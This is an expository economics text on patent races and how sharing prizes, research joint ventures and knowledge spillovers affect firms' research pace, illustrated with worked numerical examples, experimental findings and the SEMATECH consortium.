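With no contract, each firm speeds up until its marginal cost equals *P* − *v*, the prize minus the value of its place in the race. Suppose the firms now agree that the winner will pay the loser an amount *L*. Winning then brings *P* − *L*, and a firm's rule becomes

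marginal cost = *P* − *L* − *v*.

A coordinating pair raises its success rate until marginal cost equals *P* − *W*, and for identical firms *W* is 2*v*. This rule matches the individual firm's when *L* = *v*, so each loser should receive the value of the place in the race that it gives up when its rival wins. At the joint optimum that place is worth 25, so the winner pays the loser 25 and keeps 75. After subtracting the value of its own place, the winner gains a net 50, which equals its marginal cost at the jointly optimal success rate of 0.10. With three identical firms, the winner would pay each loser about 19 and keep 62.

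The economist Dale Mortensen stated the general principle in *Property Rights and Efficiency in Mating, Racing, and Related Games* (1982). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Search Frictions* (2010) summarizes the result as a rule that whoever brings about an event should keep all the gain from it, less compensation for those it harms.

Full compensation also helps firms that don't trust each other. Under the 75–25 contract, A loses nothing when B succeeds, because A gives up a place in the race worth 25 and receives a payment of 25. A's best pace is therefore 0.10 whatever pace B chooses, whereas in the winner-take-all race A had to speed up if B did. Neither firm needs to inspect the other's laboratory, though both must be able to tell who has won and how much the prize is worth.

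The contract must limit who may sign. A firm that signed, did no research and waited for A to succeed would hold a claim worth 12.5. B has no reason to close its laboratory, because it earns 25 by running it, but a free 12.5 would attract companies that never meant to compete.

### How equal shares go wrong

Some sharing may help the firms, but in the example an equal split leaves them worse off than no contract at all.

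| Winner keeps / loser gets | Success rate of each firm | Expected years to invention | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0.154 | 3.3 | 46.5 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.131 | 3.8 | 48.6 |
| 75 / 25 | 0.100 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.072 | 7.0 | 48.3 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.055 | 9.1 | 45.1 |

Suppose both firms run at a success rate of 0.10 and have promised to split the prize equally. If A wins, it collects 50 but gives up its place in the race, worth 25, for a net gain of 25. At 0.10, a little more speed costs A 50 per unit of success rate, so A gains by slowing down. If B stays at 0.10, A does best at about 0.045, which raises the value of A's place from 25 to 27.5 and lowers B's from 25 to 19.4. B then slows down too, and the two settle at about 0.055. Each firm is free-riding, because it bears the whole cost of its own research but gets half the prize whichever firm wins.

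Doraszelski considers an extreme case in which the loser can copy the winner immediately and for free, so both earn the full value of a patent. Each firm then exerts little more than half the effort that would be best for the pair, and they lose about 5 per cent of the combined value. Doraszelski also proved that racing firms do more research than the joint optimum exactly when the loser's payoff is below the value of being in the race, and less when it is above. When the loser's payoff is above that value, a firm responds to a faster rival by slowing down, and the race becomes a waiting game.

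Free-riding of this kind also occurs outside patent races. In *The Matching Process as a Noncooperative Bargaining Game* (Mortensen, 1982), people look for partners and divide the gains from a match in fixed proportions. Each ignores the partner's share when deciding how hard to look, so everyone searches too little. The finder should keep all the gains in that model because a match harms no one. Since winning a patent race does harm the loser, the efficient payment to the loser is positive but limited.

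Firms don't need to calculate that payment precisely. In the table, a payment of only 10 recovers about three-fifths of the value that racing wastes, and any payment below about 46 beats winner-take-all. The best division shifts towards equality as firms become more patient. At 1 per cent interest, each firm's place at the joint optimum is worth 40, so the winner should keep 60 and pay 40. Even an equal split would then be worth 77 to the pair, compared with 64 under winner-take-all and 80 at the joint optimum.

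These divisions are best for the firms, but a different one may be best for society. If the invention is worth 150 to everyone combined while the prize remains 100, the best division for society is about 90–10. If it is worth 200, the winner-take-all race is already close to the right speed, and any sharing does harm. If half the prize is profit taken from an older product and customers gain nothing extra, the best division for society is about 54–46.

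A government could achieve the same pace without making the winner pay the loser. Doraszelski shows that many pairs of rewards produce the same effort. In the worked example, the winner's reward must equal 62.5 plus half of the loser's. A weaker patent could cut the winner's reward to 62.5 and leave the loser with nothing, or the state could let the winner keep 100 and pay the loser 75 out of taxes. A place in the race would be worth 12.5 to a firm in the first case and 50 in the second. The firms by themselves would pick 75–25, which needs no outside money and gives none away. A pledge to donate part of the winnings, as some propose for AI profits, has the same effect as the smaller prize.

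### Contests in which speed is worth nothing

Divided prizes look even better in the contest form of the race, where firms are extremely patient and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Let *n* equal firms compete for a prize *P*, and let the winner keep a fraction *s* while the losers divide the rest equally. Effort now depends only on the gap between what a winner and a loser receive, which is *P*(*ns* − 1)/(*n* − 1). Putting this gap in place of the prize in the earlier formula, each firm spends

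*P*(*ns* − 1)/*n*².

With three firms and a prize of 90, each firm spends 20 when the winner takes everything, or 60 in total. If the winner keeps two-thirds, it receives 60 and each loser receives 15. Each firm then spends 10, or 30 in total. After this spending, the firms together keep 60 of the prize instead of 30.

If the winner keeps only a third of the prize, all three firms receive the same amount and none of them spends anything. The contest awards its prize however little the firms spend and however long they take, so this outcome looks ideal. In a real race, an invention that nobody works on is never made. The formula is a fair guide to how sharing reduces spending between patient rivals, but it doesn't show how much of the prize should be shared.

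### When one firm is the favourite

When rivals are identical, as assumed so far, a contract that raises their combined profit also raises each firm's profit. A firm favoured to win has more reason to hesitate before signing, because it expects to pay more often than it collects.

The 75–25 contract is worth 25 to A however strong B is, while a race against an equal is worth 23.2. But the race is worth more to A when B is weaker, and its value reaches 25 when A has about a 55 per cent chance of winning. If A's chance were any higher, A would refuse to sign. Lowering the payment from 25 to 10 raises this limit only to about 57 per cent.

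Suppose B must spend four times as much as A to reach any given success rate. A would then win the race about three times in four, and racing would be worth 31.9 to A and 8.8 to B. A would reject the 75–25 contract and even the 90–10 contract, which is worth 29.3 to it. The two firms could still gain by slowing down, because their combined value is 40.7 in the race and 42.0 at the joint optimum.

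Under Mortensen's principle, the winner pays the loser what the loser's place in the race is worth at the joint optimum, so A owes B 8.4 if A wins, and B owes A 33.6 if B wins. These terms give both firms the right pace and leave A with 33.6, a gain of 1.7. But B's place falls from 8.8 to 8.4, so now B is the one that won't sign. A can solve this by paying B 1 at the outset, which doesn't affect either laboratory's pace because B keeps the money whoever wins. Such side payments let firms set the payments between winner and loser for efficiency and decide separately how to divide the benefit.

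In practice, the side payment may take the form of shares. In *Strategic Acquisitions and Investments in a Duopoly Patent Race under Uncertainty*, Kyle and Meng modelled a large firm that can buy part or all of a smaller rival at any point in the race. A minority stake gives the large firm part of the reward if the rival wins, so it has less reason to start a race of its own. An outright purchase lets it run both laboratories for their combined profit. The large firm tends to buy a stake when the rival is ahead but runs into technical trouble. It tends to buy the whole company when its own research has gone badly and head-to-head competition is about to begin.

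Making a deal in this model costs 20 per cent of the sum paid, and some races end without a deal. The small firm can refuse any offer, but it can't promise to hold back, so only buying it changes what it will do. A merger also goes much further than a contract about payments, because it ends the rivalry permanently, including in later products. Competition authorities may object to either arrangement.

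### Sharing imposed by law

Patent law can give losers a share without a contract. In *The case for permissive patents*, de Meza, La Manna and McLeod (1989) argued that the law could and should allow several prizes for one invention. They thought even abolishing patents might improve matters, because late finishers would then earn more.

Later proposals focused on people who make the same invention independently. Independent invention is generally no defence against a claim of patent infringement, so a rival that filed slightly earlier can stop a firm from using its own discovery. Maurer and Scotchmer (1998), in *The Independent-Invention Defense in Intellectual Property*, proposed allowing this defence. In their model, any firm can get the invention for certain by paying a fixed cost, so every laboratory after the first only duplicates work. Letting independent inventors use their inventions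 makes the market less profitable for every firm that enters, so fewer enter.

In reality, a second laboratory also raises the chance of success. In *Prior User Rights*, Shapiro (2005) included this effect by letting two firms each choose how likely they are to succeed. If only one succeeds, it has a monopoly. If both do, one gets the patent and the other may still use its own invention. The two then compete for customers, which is the main difference from a private contract. In a market with a straight-line demand curve where a monopolist would earn 100 and its customers would gain 50, two firms that each choose how much to produce would earn about 44 each, and their customers would gain about 89. Together, the firms would earn about 11 less than the monopolist, but society as a whole would be about 28 better off.

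Smaller rewards do lead each firm to try less hard, so Shapiro proposes lengthening the patent until the incentive is restored. Letting two inventors share the market is then better for society if competition between them causes fewer lost sales per unit of profit than monopoly does, as it does when demand is a straight line. The rights also weaken the tendency to choose similar projects that Dasgupta and Maskin described. A firm earns less when its rival succeeds too, so it prefers an approach that might work when the rival's fails. But if the two would compete so fiercely that neither made a profit, this preference could become too strong and lead both firms to choose unpromising projects just to be different.

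Shapiro thought secrecy was the main drawback, because an inventor who can keep using an invention without a patent has less reason to publish it. When Shapiro wrote, American law protected prior users only for business methods, while European law was far more generous. The America Invents Act of 2011 extended the defence to other fields, but it still requires a year of commercial use before the rival files, so it does not help a laboratory that finishes a month after its rival.

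*Runner‐up Patents* (Henry, 2010) proposed a right that would cover that laboratory. Anyone who makes the invention within a set time after the first inventor would share the patent, and lawmakers could vary this window as they now vary patent length. Henry accepts that runner-up patents may reduce the incentive to do research but finds that the gains from competition outweigh this under very general conditions.

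In *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, Denicolò and Franzoni (2010) disagree, arguing that permissive rules may turn the race into a waiting game and invite wasteful repetition. Accounting for both effects, they find that winner-take-all is the better rule in a broad range of cases, especially in highly innovative industries. The objection about repetition applies to runner-up patents but not to a private contract, because a runner-up patent rewards the loser only if it continues and duplicates the invention. Under the 75–25 contract, the loser can stop research as soon as its rival succeeds and still collect 25.

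Easy imitation raises a similar difficulty. In *When should a winner take all, or pay some*, Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel studied two firms that each decide whether to innovate or wait and copy. Industry profits are highest when firms neither delay innovation nor rush into it. In every case they consider, the best imitation cost for society is above zero, so a law that made copying free would go too far.

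IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) describes a study of close patent races, in which two companies filed for the same invention without knowing about each other because applications stay secret for a time. The losers were almost three times as likely as the winners to abandon the invention, while the winners did 14 per cent more follow-up work. A runner-up right would let some of those losers continue with what they had already made.

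Some sharing happens even without new laws, as Katz and Ordover warned, because rivals can often work around a patent. If the loser in the worked example already expected to take 25 from the winner through imitation, the firms would race at the right pace without any contract. A further payment of 25 would split the prize equally, which leaves both firms worse off.

### Experiments with races and divided prizes

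Laboratory experiments can test whether people respond to a race as the models assume. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) recruited 94 participants in Montreal, who played 470 two-person races. The first player to reach 16 points won 20 tokens, worth 5 Canadian dollars. In each round, players could do nothing, buy one point for 0.2 tokens or buy two points for 0.8. If both invested, each received an extra point, to represent what firms learn from each other. Some races began level, and in others one player started two or four points ahead.

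Much as in the step race of Fudenberg and colleagues, level players should both sprint, while a player two or more points behind should quit and let the leader slow down. Participants followed this pattern loosely. In the longer races, they bought an average of 1.65 points a round when level, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind. But players two points behind bought the maximum 61 per cent of the time instead of quitting, and leaders two points ahead bought the maximum 73 per cent of the time instead of slowing down.

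| Starting position in the longer races | Share of achievable earnings lost: theory | Share lost: experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 38% | 27% |
| One player two points ahead | 0% | 20% |
| One player four points ahead | 0% | 14% |

In theory, a sharing agreement would prevent little waste once one firm has a clear lead. The losses in the uneven races suggest that there is still waste to prevent at that stage if people in firms are as reluctant to give up as these participants, although the leader will be less willing to sign. Part of the reluctance was inexperience, since play moved closer to the theory in the second half of each session. A company with a research board and months to decide may give up sooner than someone deciding about a few cents, or it may hold on longer because managers' careers depend on the project.

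Earlier experiments, which Kassab and Xie review, give the theory uneven support. Daniel Zizzo tested a race with random progress in 2002 and found that leaders did not invest more than followers, contrary to the prediction. In a 2005 experiment, Damiano Silipo let players choose whether to cooperate on their research. They were more likely to cooperate when they started level, and they tended to stop as the finish approached. This fits the argument for signing early and suggests that an agreement needs to be binding.

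None of these races varied how the players divided the prize, apart from splitting it after a tie. Timothy Cason, William Masters and Roman Sheremeta varied the division in contests that were not races. They compared a contest that the best performer won outright, a lottery in which a player's chance of winning equalled their share of total effort, and a contest that divided the prize in proportion to effort. Effort was highest when the best performer took everything. The lottery and the proportional division give a player the same average earnings for the same effort, so someone indifferent to risk should work equally hard in both. But participants worked harder in the lottery, perhaps because they enjoyed winning for its own sake.

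The 75–25 contract insures the loser by paying it 25 however little it has done, whereas under a proportional division every unit of effort still earns a larger share. In another experiment, the same three economists found that proportional prizes also attracted more entrants, because weaker contestants no longer expected to leave with nothing, and total achievement rose. Firms that wanted to reduce racing by rewarding each laboratory in proportion to its research might therefore end up with more laboratories and more spending.

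Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, ran an innovation contest at a large life sciences company. They offered some participants a single prize for the best entry and others the same total divided among the ten best. The single prize produced significantly more novel work, and teams responded to the difference much more than individuals did. If laboratories behave like these contestants, dividing the prize may reduce originality somewhat, as well as speed. However, the contestants didn't choose how to divide the money, and they weren't spending their own.

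Prizes for second and third place also differ from an equal payment to all losers in that they can increase total effort. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, show that when luck occasionally produces extreme results, contestants can work harder in total for prizes spread over many ranks than for a single prize. Extreme luck often decides first place in such a contest, and a little more effort does more to improve a contestant's position lower down. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, find that a single prize draws out the most effort if contestants can also choose how risky their projects are. Laboratories do choose their own risks, so the second result probably applies to them, but firms that want less racing don't need to settle which result applies if they pay every loser the same amount.

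## Joint research ventures and what they pool

Prize-sharing can slow a race, but it doesn't stop two laboratories from running the same experiments. A research joint venture can slow the race and prevent this duplication, depending on what the partners pool. They may pool budgets, facilities, results or rights to the final product, and many ventures combine several of these.

### Budgets, facilities, results and product rights

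Partners that pool only their budgets keep separate laboratories and let a committee set the spending of both. In the worked example with a prize of 100, the committee would lower each firm's success rate from 0.154 to the joint optimum of 0.100, the same rate as under the 75–25 contract. Unlike that contract, this arrangement works only if the committee can see what each laboratory really does. The laboratories may also keep repeating each other's work unless the committee assigns them different approaches.

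Pooling facilities means closing at least one laboratory. This ends duplication and saves equipment and administration, but the partners then try fewer approaches, and further speed costs more in a laboratory that is already working hard. In the worked example, two laboratories, each with a success rate of 0.10, together cost 5 a year. A single laboratory with a rate of 0.20 would cost 10, so closing the other makes sense only if it saves more than 5 a year in fixed costs.

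If partners pool their results, none has to rediscover what another already knows. But unless they also share the costs, each has a reason to wait for the others' discoveries, much as firms do under an equal split of the prize. Katz and Ordover describe an extreme case in which two firms sell identical products, compete until the price equals their cost, and must share with each other any way they find to cut costs. Any saving then lowers the price by the same amount, so customers get the whole benefit and neither firm has a reason to do research.

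Partners can avoid that outcome by also pooling their rights to the product, for instance through a joint company that makes and sells it. They then keep more of the value of their research, but customers face a monopoly. Some of the same effect can arise without a joint company. Katz and Ordover point out that if a partner's share of the research costs rises with its sales, each extra unit costs it more to supply, which tends to reduce output.

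### A race with a research stage and a development stage

A model can show the value of sharing results only if it includes results that come before the final invention. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, working paper 1985, published 1987) splits Lee and Wilde's race into two equally difficult stages, research and development. A firm must finish research before starting development. The research result earns nothing by itself, and the first firm to complete development takes the prize. Each firm always knows which stage its rival has reached.

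If each stage has the same costs as in the worked example, and the prize is still 100 and the interest rate 10 per cent, the firms' pace depends heavily on their positions.

| Position | Success rate | Value of a firm's place |
|---|---|---|
| Both in research | 0.059 each | 6.2 each |
| One in development, one in research | 0.128 for the leader, 0.043 for the follower | 35.8 for the leader, 2.0 for the follower |
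| Both in development | 0.154 each | 23.2 each |

The follower works slowly because finishing its research would only bring it level with the leader, a position worth 23.2. If it catches up, both firms speed up. The follower can now win the prize, and the leader gives up less by winning because its position has fallen in value from 35.8 to 23.2. Grossman and Shapiro proved that a leader always works harder than a follower and that both work hardest when they are level in development. Participants' effort in Kassab and Xie's experiment followed the same order.

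The effect of a firm first pulling ahead is less certain. In most of Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, the leader sped up if the follower stayed in the race. The follower never sped up in the simulations, although they built a small example in which it would.

Once the leader has finished its research, any further research by the follower is repetition. A joint venture for the research stage avoids this by giving both firms the result as soon as either laboratory succeeds. A committee sets the research budgets during the venture, and the firms then compete in development as before.

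| Arrangement | Combined value at the start | Expected years to invention |
|---|---|---|
| Race through both stages | 12.5 | 15.1 |
| Race, but the leader sells its research result | 16.8 | 10.2 |
| Joint venture for research, then a race | 17.2 | 11.8 |
| Joint venture for research, then a race under the 75–25 contract | 19.1 | 13.1 |

The venture hardly changes the pace of research. It raises the firms' combined value because both laboratories start development at the same time. Without the venture, one would still be working on a problem its rival had already solved.

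A licence sold halfway through does almost as well as a venture in this example, which assumes that the leader can charge the follower the full value of the result. That supports Katz and Ordover's warning against comparing a venture with no sharing. The prospect of selling a licence makes firms race harder in the research stage, so they earn slightly less than in a venture, but customers get the invention sooner. Grossman and Shapiro found that whenever firms would otherwise have agreed on a licence, a venture is better for them.

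Licensing can also fail because the firm that owns the innovation can set a high price. Katz and Ordover consider two firms, A and B, that operate in separate markets and need the same innovation. Suppose it is worth 100 to each firm and costs 60 to develop. Together the firms would net 140 if only one of them developed it, but 80 if both did. If B waits to buy a licence, A can charge up to 100 once it has the innovation. B would rather do the research itself and keep 40, and A reasons the same way, so both pay the 60. The firms can avoid this duplication by agreeing on the licence price before either has the innovation.

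### How a venture can lower its members' profits

A research venture guarantees that its members start development even with each other, and they spend most when they are even. Without the venture, one firm might finish development while the other was still doing research, or the firm that was behind might quit.

Suppose the interest rate is 1 per cent and every active laboratory has an additional fixed cost of 1 a year. A follower that caught up would then hold a position worth 27.5, but completing its research would cost 31.6 on average, even at the cheapest pace. It therefore quits, leaving the leader with a project worth 60. A venture would give both firms the research result, and they would then race in development, where their positions are worth only 54.9 together. At the start, the whole project is worth 24.4 to the two firms combined without a venture and 21.7 with one.

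Grossman and Shapiro's simulations covered a wide range of prizes, fixed costs, interest rates and cost curves. Some ventures reduced combined profit when fixed costs were large or the prize was small, in cases where the follower would otherwise have quit. Such a venture may still be profitable overall, because it also reduces spending in the research stage. They note that a venture can lower profits even when the follower would not have quit, if firms have only two speeds to choose from and do not discount the future.

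The firms could avoid the loss by sharing the prize as well. If the winner in the low-interest example paid the loser about 32, development would be worth 63.7 to the pair. The whole project would be worth 29.8, more than with either the race or the venture alone. Grossman and Shapiro ruled out joint work in development because they regarded development work as specific to each firm. A payment from winner to loser needs no joint work, so the firms could still use one at that stage.

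### Joint budgets when knowledge leaks

So far, one firm's progress has hurt its rival unless the two agreed to share it. But much industrial research also leaks to rivals, which gives a committee a reason to spend more. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that do research to lower their production costs and then decide how much to sell. Neither can win a patent that shuts the other out. When A's research cuts its own unit cost by 1, it also cuts B's by β, a fraction that measures the spillover.

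A's research lowers B's costs by a fraction β of A's own saving, but it also makes A a tougher competitor. In this market, a firm's output rises with twice its own cost saving and falls with its rival's saving, so B's output changes in proportion to 2β − 1. A's research therefore helps B on balance if more than half of the saving leaks and hurts B if less than half does. A committee setting both budgets takes this effect into account, so it spends more than the firms would separately in the first case and less in the second.

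For example, suppose the price is 110 minus the firms' total output, unit costs start at 50, and a firm pays 2*x*² to cut its own unit cost by *x*. With a spillover of 80 per cent, setting budgets jointly raises each firm's research spending from 41 to 107 and lowers the price from 64.5 to 61.2. With a spillover of 20 per cent, setting budgets jointly lowers each firm's spending from 93 to 38 and raises the price from 64.5 to 66.5.

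Research stays below the social optimum under every arrangement in the model. If less than about 40 per cent of the saving leaks, separate firms come closest to the optimum. The 1988 article got this wrong, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected it in an erratum. The erratum also notes that general research leaks more than work on a particular product, and that partners learn more from each other than outsiders learn from them. If partners run an integrated laboratory, the spillover between them may be complete.

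A venture can therefore change the spillover as well as respond to it. In *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (1992), Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang compared ventures that pool budgets, results, both or neither. Prices were lowest and profits highest when all firms in the industry pooled both, as Kamien and Zang recall in *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (1993). The example above gives the same ranking. In the table, the spillover starts at 20 per cent and rises to 100 per cent when the partners share their results.

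| What the firms pool | Research spending per firm | Total cut in unit cost | Price | Profit per firm | Value to firms and customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93 | 8.2 | 64.5 | 424 | 1,880 |
| Budgets | 38 | 5.2 | 66.5 | 435 | 1,815 |
| Results | 28 | 7.5 | 65.0 | 478 | 1,969 |
| Budgets and results | 147 | 17.1 | 58.6 | 514 | 2,351 |
| Budgets, results and sales | 200 | 20.0 | 70.0 | 600 | 2,000 |

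When firms share results but set their research budgets separately, spending falls by more than two-thirds, because each firm knows that its rival will benefit equally. Production costs still fall by almost as much as they would without sharing, since both firms use every discovery. Research spending is therefore a poor measure of what a venture achieves. If the firms also set their budgets jointly, they no longer free-ride, and both customers and firms do much better. If they sell jointly as well, they do the most research but charge more than firms with no agreement. Selling jointly would also earn them more, so the authorities have a reason to watch what research partners do in the product market.

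The gains from a joint venture depend on how fiercely the partners compete afterwards. Michael Katz showed in 1986 that a venture is less likely to cut research when competition is softer or the partners' products differ more. Katz and Ordover explain that close competitors pass most of their savings on to customers, so they have the strongest reason to use a joint budget to limit research.

### Why race and spillover models give different advice

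Joint budgets reduce research in the race models, which is often their purpose, but they can increase it in the spillover model. Katz and Ordover put both results in a single framework by asking whether a little more research by one firm helps or harms the others.

With two firms, the answer depends on two numbers. Let *a* be what a firm gains when its rival wins, divided by what it gains when it wins itself. Let *s* be the change in B's chance of winning when A's research raises A's own chance by one percentage point. Joint budgets increase research if

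*a* + *s* > 0.

In a winner-take-all race, *a* is zero and *s* is negative, because A's extra effort makes it more likely to beat B. Joint budgets therefore reduce research. If knowledge leaks during the race, A's work may help B succeed, and *s* can become positive. If the winner's invention is easy to copy, *a* rises towards one. Suppose A's extra effort raises its own chance of winning by ten percentage points and lowers B's by four. Joint budgets then increase research only if a loser gains more than 40 per cent of what a winner gains.

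The advice of the race models therefore fits better when patents are strong, and that of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin when they are weak. What the firms sell also matters. A maker of computer chips may benefit when a software company succeeds, because better software makes its chips more useful. For such a pair, *a* is positive even with perfect patents, and joint budgets are likely to increase research.

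The models also differ in how firms' research compares with what society needs. In the spillover model, firms always do too little research, so a joint budget that increases it helps customers as well as the firms, provided that the partners still compete for sales. In a race, firms may do too much or too little, so knowing whether an agreement raises or lowers research isn't enough to judge whether it is worthwhile. Katz and Ordover add that a venture may benefit society even if it cuts a research budget that was already too small, provided that it spreads the results widely enough.

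### Why partners stop sharing near the market

A joint venture that makes sense at the start of a project may no longer make sense near the end. *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development* (Erkal and Minehart, 2008) studies two firms that must each complete the same series of steps before they can sell a product. After each success, the leader can offer to sell what it has learned. The firms agree on a sale whenever it raises their combined profit.

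Suppose research costs each firm 1 a year, a firm selling alone earns 10 a year, and two competing sellers earn 4 each. Firm A has finished its research and firm B has one step left. If A shares its last result, the pair earns 8 a year. If it doesn't, A earns 10 and B spends 1, so the pair earns 9 a year until B finishes, and they won't share. If competing sellers earned 4.6 each, the pair would earn 9.2 by sharing, so they would share.

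Earlier in the race, A has finished the first of two steps, B hasn't, and neither has anything to sell. If A shares at this point, B may finish first, and one of them will start earning the 10 sooner. In this example, that advantage outweighs the risk of shortening A's monopoly, as long as B would stay in the race either way. The firms therefore share the first step and keep the second to themselves. Erkal and Minehart proved that when followers never quit, firms that stop sharing do so when they are close to having a product to sell, and don't start again. The result holds for two-step and three-step projects, and also when one firm has higher research costs than the other throughout.

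Damiano Silipo's 2005 experiment tested a model that makes a similar prediction about joint ventures. In the model, firms that start level cooperate to the end if they expect to collude on sales, but separate before the last stage if they expect to compete seriously for customers. Firms one step apart cooperate only if the project would otherwise lose money and cooperation saves a lot, and firms further apart never cooperate. The experiment's 86 races supported these predictions, though less clearly than the theory suggests.

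In the published version of their paper, Erkal and Minehart (2014) name two conditions that can reverse the pattern. The first is that two sellers in the market would earn very little. A follower with a long way to go may then quit, leaving the leader with a permanent monopoly, so the leader refuses to share early on. A follower within one step of the end will stay in anyway, so the leader may as well sell it the last result. The second condition is that the firms differ in research ability. If B is good at early research but expensive at development, sharing an early result only moves B on to work it does badly.

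A low return to the second seller doesn't always prevent early sharing. In Erkal and Minehart's 2008 paper, the two firms always share the first step if a firm beaten to the market would quit at once. They will never compete for customers, and two laboratories working on the last step will probably reach the monopoly sooner than one. Under similar conditions, Grossman and Shapiro's firms may lose by sharing because they can spend more per year once they are level, whereas Erkal and Minehart's laboratories work at a fixed pace.

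Erkal and Minehart cite some evidence that fits the usual pattern. Josh Lerner and Robert Merges found that most biotechnology alliances in their sample began at the earliest stages of research, before animal studies or clinical trials. Joanne Oxley and Rachelle Sampson found that direct competitors in electronics and telecommunications equipment were reluctant to add joint manufacturing or marketing to their research alliances. Both findings have other possible explanations. Small biotechnology firms often need a partner's money early, and competitors who make or sell products together may worry about antitrust law.

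### Hidden knowledge and hidden effort

Even when sharing knowledge is profitable for the partners as a group, each may prefer to receive it and give little away. In *Licensing and the Sharing of Knowledge in Research Joint Ventures*, Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington (1991, published 1992) note that the founders of the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an American consortium, were at first reluctant to send it their best researchers. The three economists look for payments that would induce partners to reveal what they know without distorting the research that follows.

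In their model, firms first decide how much of their private knowledge to reveal. A firm can hide knowledge but can't pretend to have more than it does, and only the best-informed firm has anything useful to teach the others. Each firm then chooses its research effort, which nobody else can observe.

Rewarding the best-informed firm with a larger prize if it wins, and charging the others a fee if they win, can distort effort. The best-informed firm may work too hard, while the others work too little because they keep less of what they earn. Bhattacharya and colleagues solve this by adding an entry fee, which every other firm pays to the best-informed one before the second stage begins. Like the side payment in the prize-sharing example, the entry fee doesn't distort effort, because the firms have already paid it.

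The solution also requires the best-informed firm to be able to limit how many others compete. Entry fees and limits on entry both look anticompetitive, and some partners may be unable to pay in advance. If the firms can use only licence fees paid out of later profits, they may not reach the ideal outcome unless success is likely enough or there are enough competitors.

In many ventures, each partner knows something useful that the others don't. d'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet (1998) extended the analysis to this case in *Knowledge as a public good*. They found payments that lead every partner to reveal everything and then work at the right pace. But these payments guarantee each firm an expected profit only if it signs before learning what it will know. A firm that already knows it has a valuable discovery may refuse to join.

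Partners may also conceal how good they are at research. Gandal and Scotchmer (1993), in *Coordinating Research Through Research Joint Ventures*, showed that a venture can still choose the investments that maximize joint profit. It can base payments partly on later evidence of each firm's ability, and the payments can add up to the money available while every firm remains willing to join. These aims conflict again if firms can hide both their ability and their investment. Gandal and Scotchmer identified a condition under which the venture could still choose the right investments, but only if the payments no longer have to add up to the money available.

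A shared laboratory eases some of these problems. Katz and Ordover note that partners can measure the money going into it much more easily than they can judge the value of a discovery before using it. This may justify closing a separate laboratory even when the partners lose some variety, but it doesn't ensure that they send their best people to the shared one.

### Rivals outside the venture

Restraint by the members of a venture also benefits any competitor that stays out. If a third identical firm, C, joins the race in the single-stage worked example and all three firms compete independently, each firm's place in the race is worth 16.1. If A and B instead set their budgets jointly while C remains independent, they each lower their success rate from 0.168 to 0.133. They would cut much further if C were part of the venture, but with C outside it, a deeper cut would give C too large an advantage.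 A and B each gain only 0.6, while C gains 2.1.

C would do slightly better still by joining, since belonging to a venture of all three firms is worth 18.9 to it and staying out is worth 18.3. With five firms, the last one would rather stay out, because joining is worth 12.8 and staying out is worth 13.7. Katz and Ordover recognised this problem, arguing that firms may avoid cooperating even if the law allows it. They expected this whether a venture slows research or increases it, because outsiders can also benefit from knowledge that leaks out.

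How C responds depends on how firms pay for research. In the example, firms pay yearly, as in Lee and Wilde's model, and C slows down a little when A and B do because the threat of losing is smaller. In Loury's model, where firms pay at the start, C would spend more because its money is more likely to win the prize against slower rivals. C's extra effort would then offset some of the venture's slowdown.

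A venture may even attract a competitor that would otherwise stay out. Suppose only A and B are in the race and C would have to spend 17 to set up a laboratory. In an open race, C's place would be worth 16.1, so it would stay out. If C expects A and B to keep setting their budgets jointly, its place is worth 18.3 and it enters. A and B's combined value then falls to 33.5, compared with 46.5 if they had raced each other without C. They could deter C by agreeing in advance to dissolve the venture if anyone enters, provided C believes them.

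A venture can sell outsiders licences to its results. But Katz and Ordover report work by Katz and Carl Shapiro showing that larger ventures tend to license less widely. Each new licensee takes some business from firms that already have the technology, and a venture with more members takes more of those losses into account. In some markets, a single inventor would therefore spread an invention more widely than a venture would.

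A leading firm may also gain by selling its knowledge to competitors during the race. Spiegel (2008), in *Licensing interim R&D knowledge*, studied a contest among three firms and found that the leader is often better off selling to one or both of the others than protecting its lead. The leader collects a fee, and a buyer may succeed where the leader fails.

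## What research consortia did to spending and to prices

In theory, a joint venture can raise or lower its members' research spending. The best-known American consortium, SEMATECH, seems to have lowered it. Fourteen American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH in the late 1980s, after Japanese producers took a large share of the world market. Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, up to $15 million a year, and the Defense Department contributed just under half of a budget of about $200 million. SEMATECH tested manufacturing equipment and developed production methods for its members. It did not design or sell chips, and it set no limit on what members spent on their own research.

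### SEMATECH and its members' research budgets

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, considered two reasons why firms might join SEMATECH. The first was to commit themselves to research that leaks to rivals, which each firm would otherwise leave to the others. Members' total spending on research would then rise, but by no more than the about $100 million a year they paid in. The second was to share results, so that one joint experiment replaced several identical ones. Their spending would then fall.

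Irwin and Klenow studied 71 American firms listed as semiconductor makers between 1970 and 1993, including six SEMATECH members. After SEMATECH opened, research spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 per cent of sales among members, but from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent among other firms. After allowing for each firm's age, its earlier spending and lasting differences between firms, they estimated that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 per cent of sales. For the members in the sample, that was a reduction of about $300 million a year.

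The comparison shows only how members changed relative to outsiders. If outsiders spent more to keep up with the consortium, the gap would appear even if members had cut nothing. Firms also chose whether to join, and those that joined may have been planning smaller budgets anyway.

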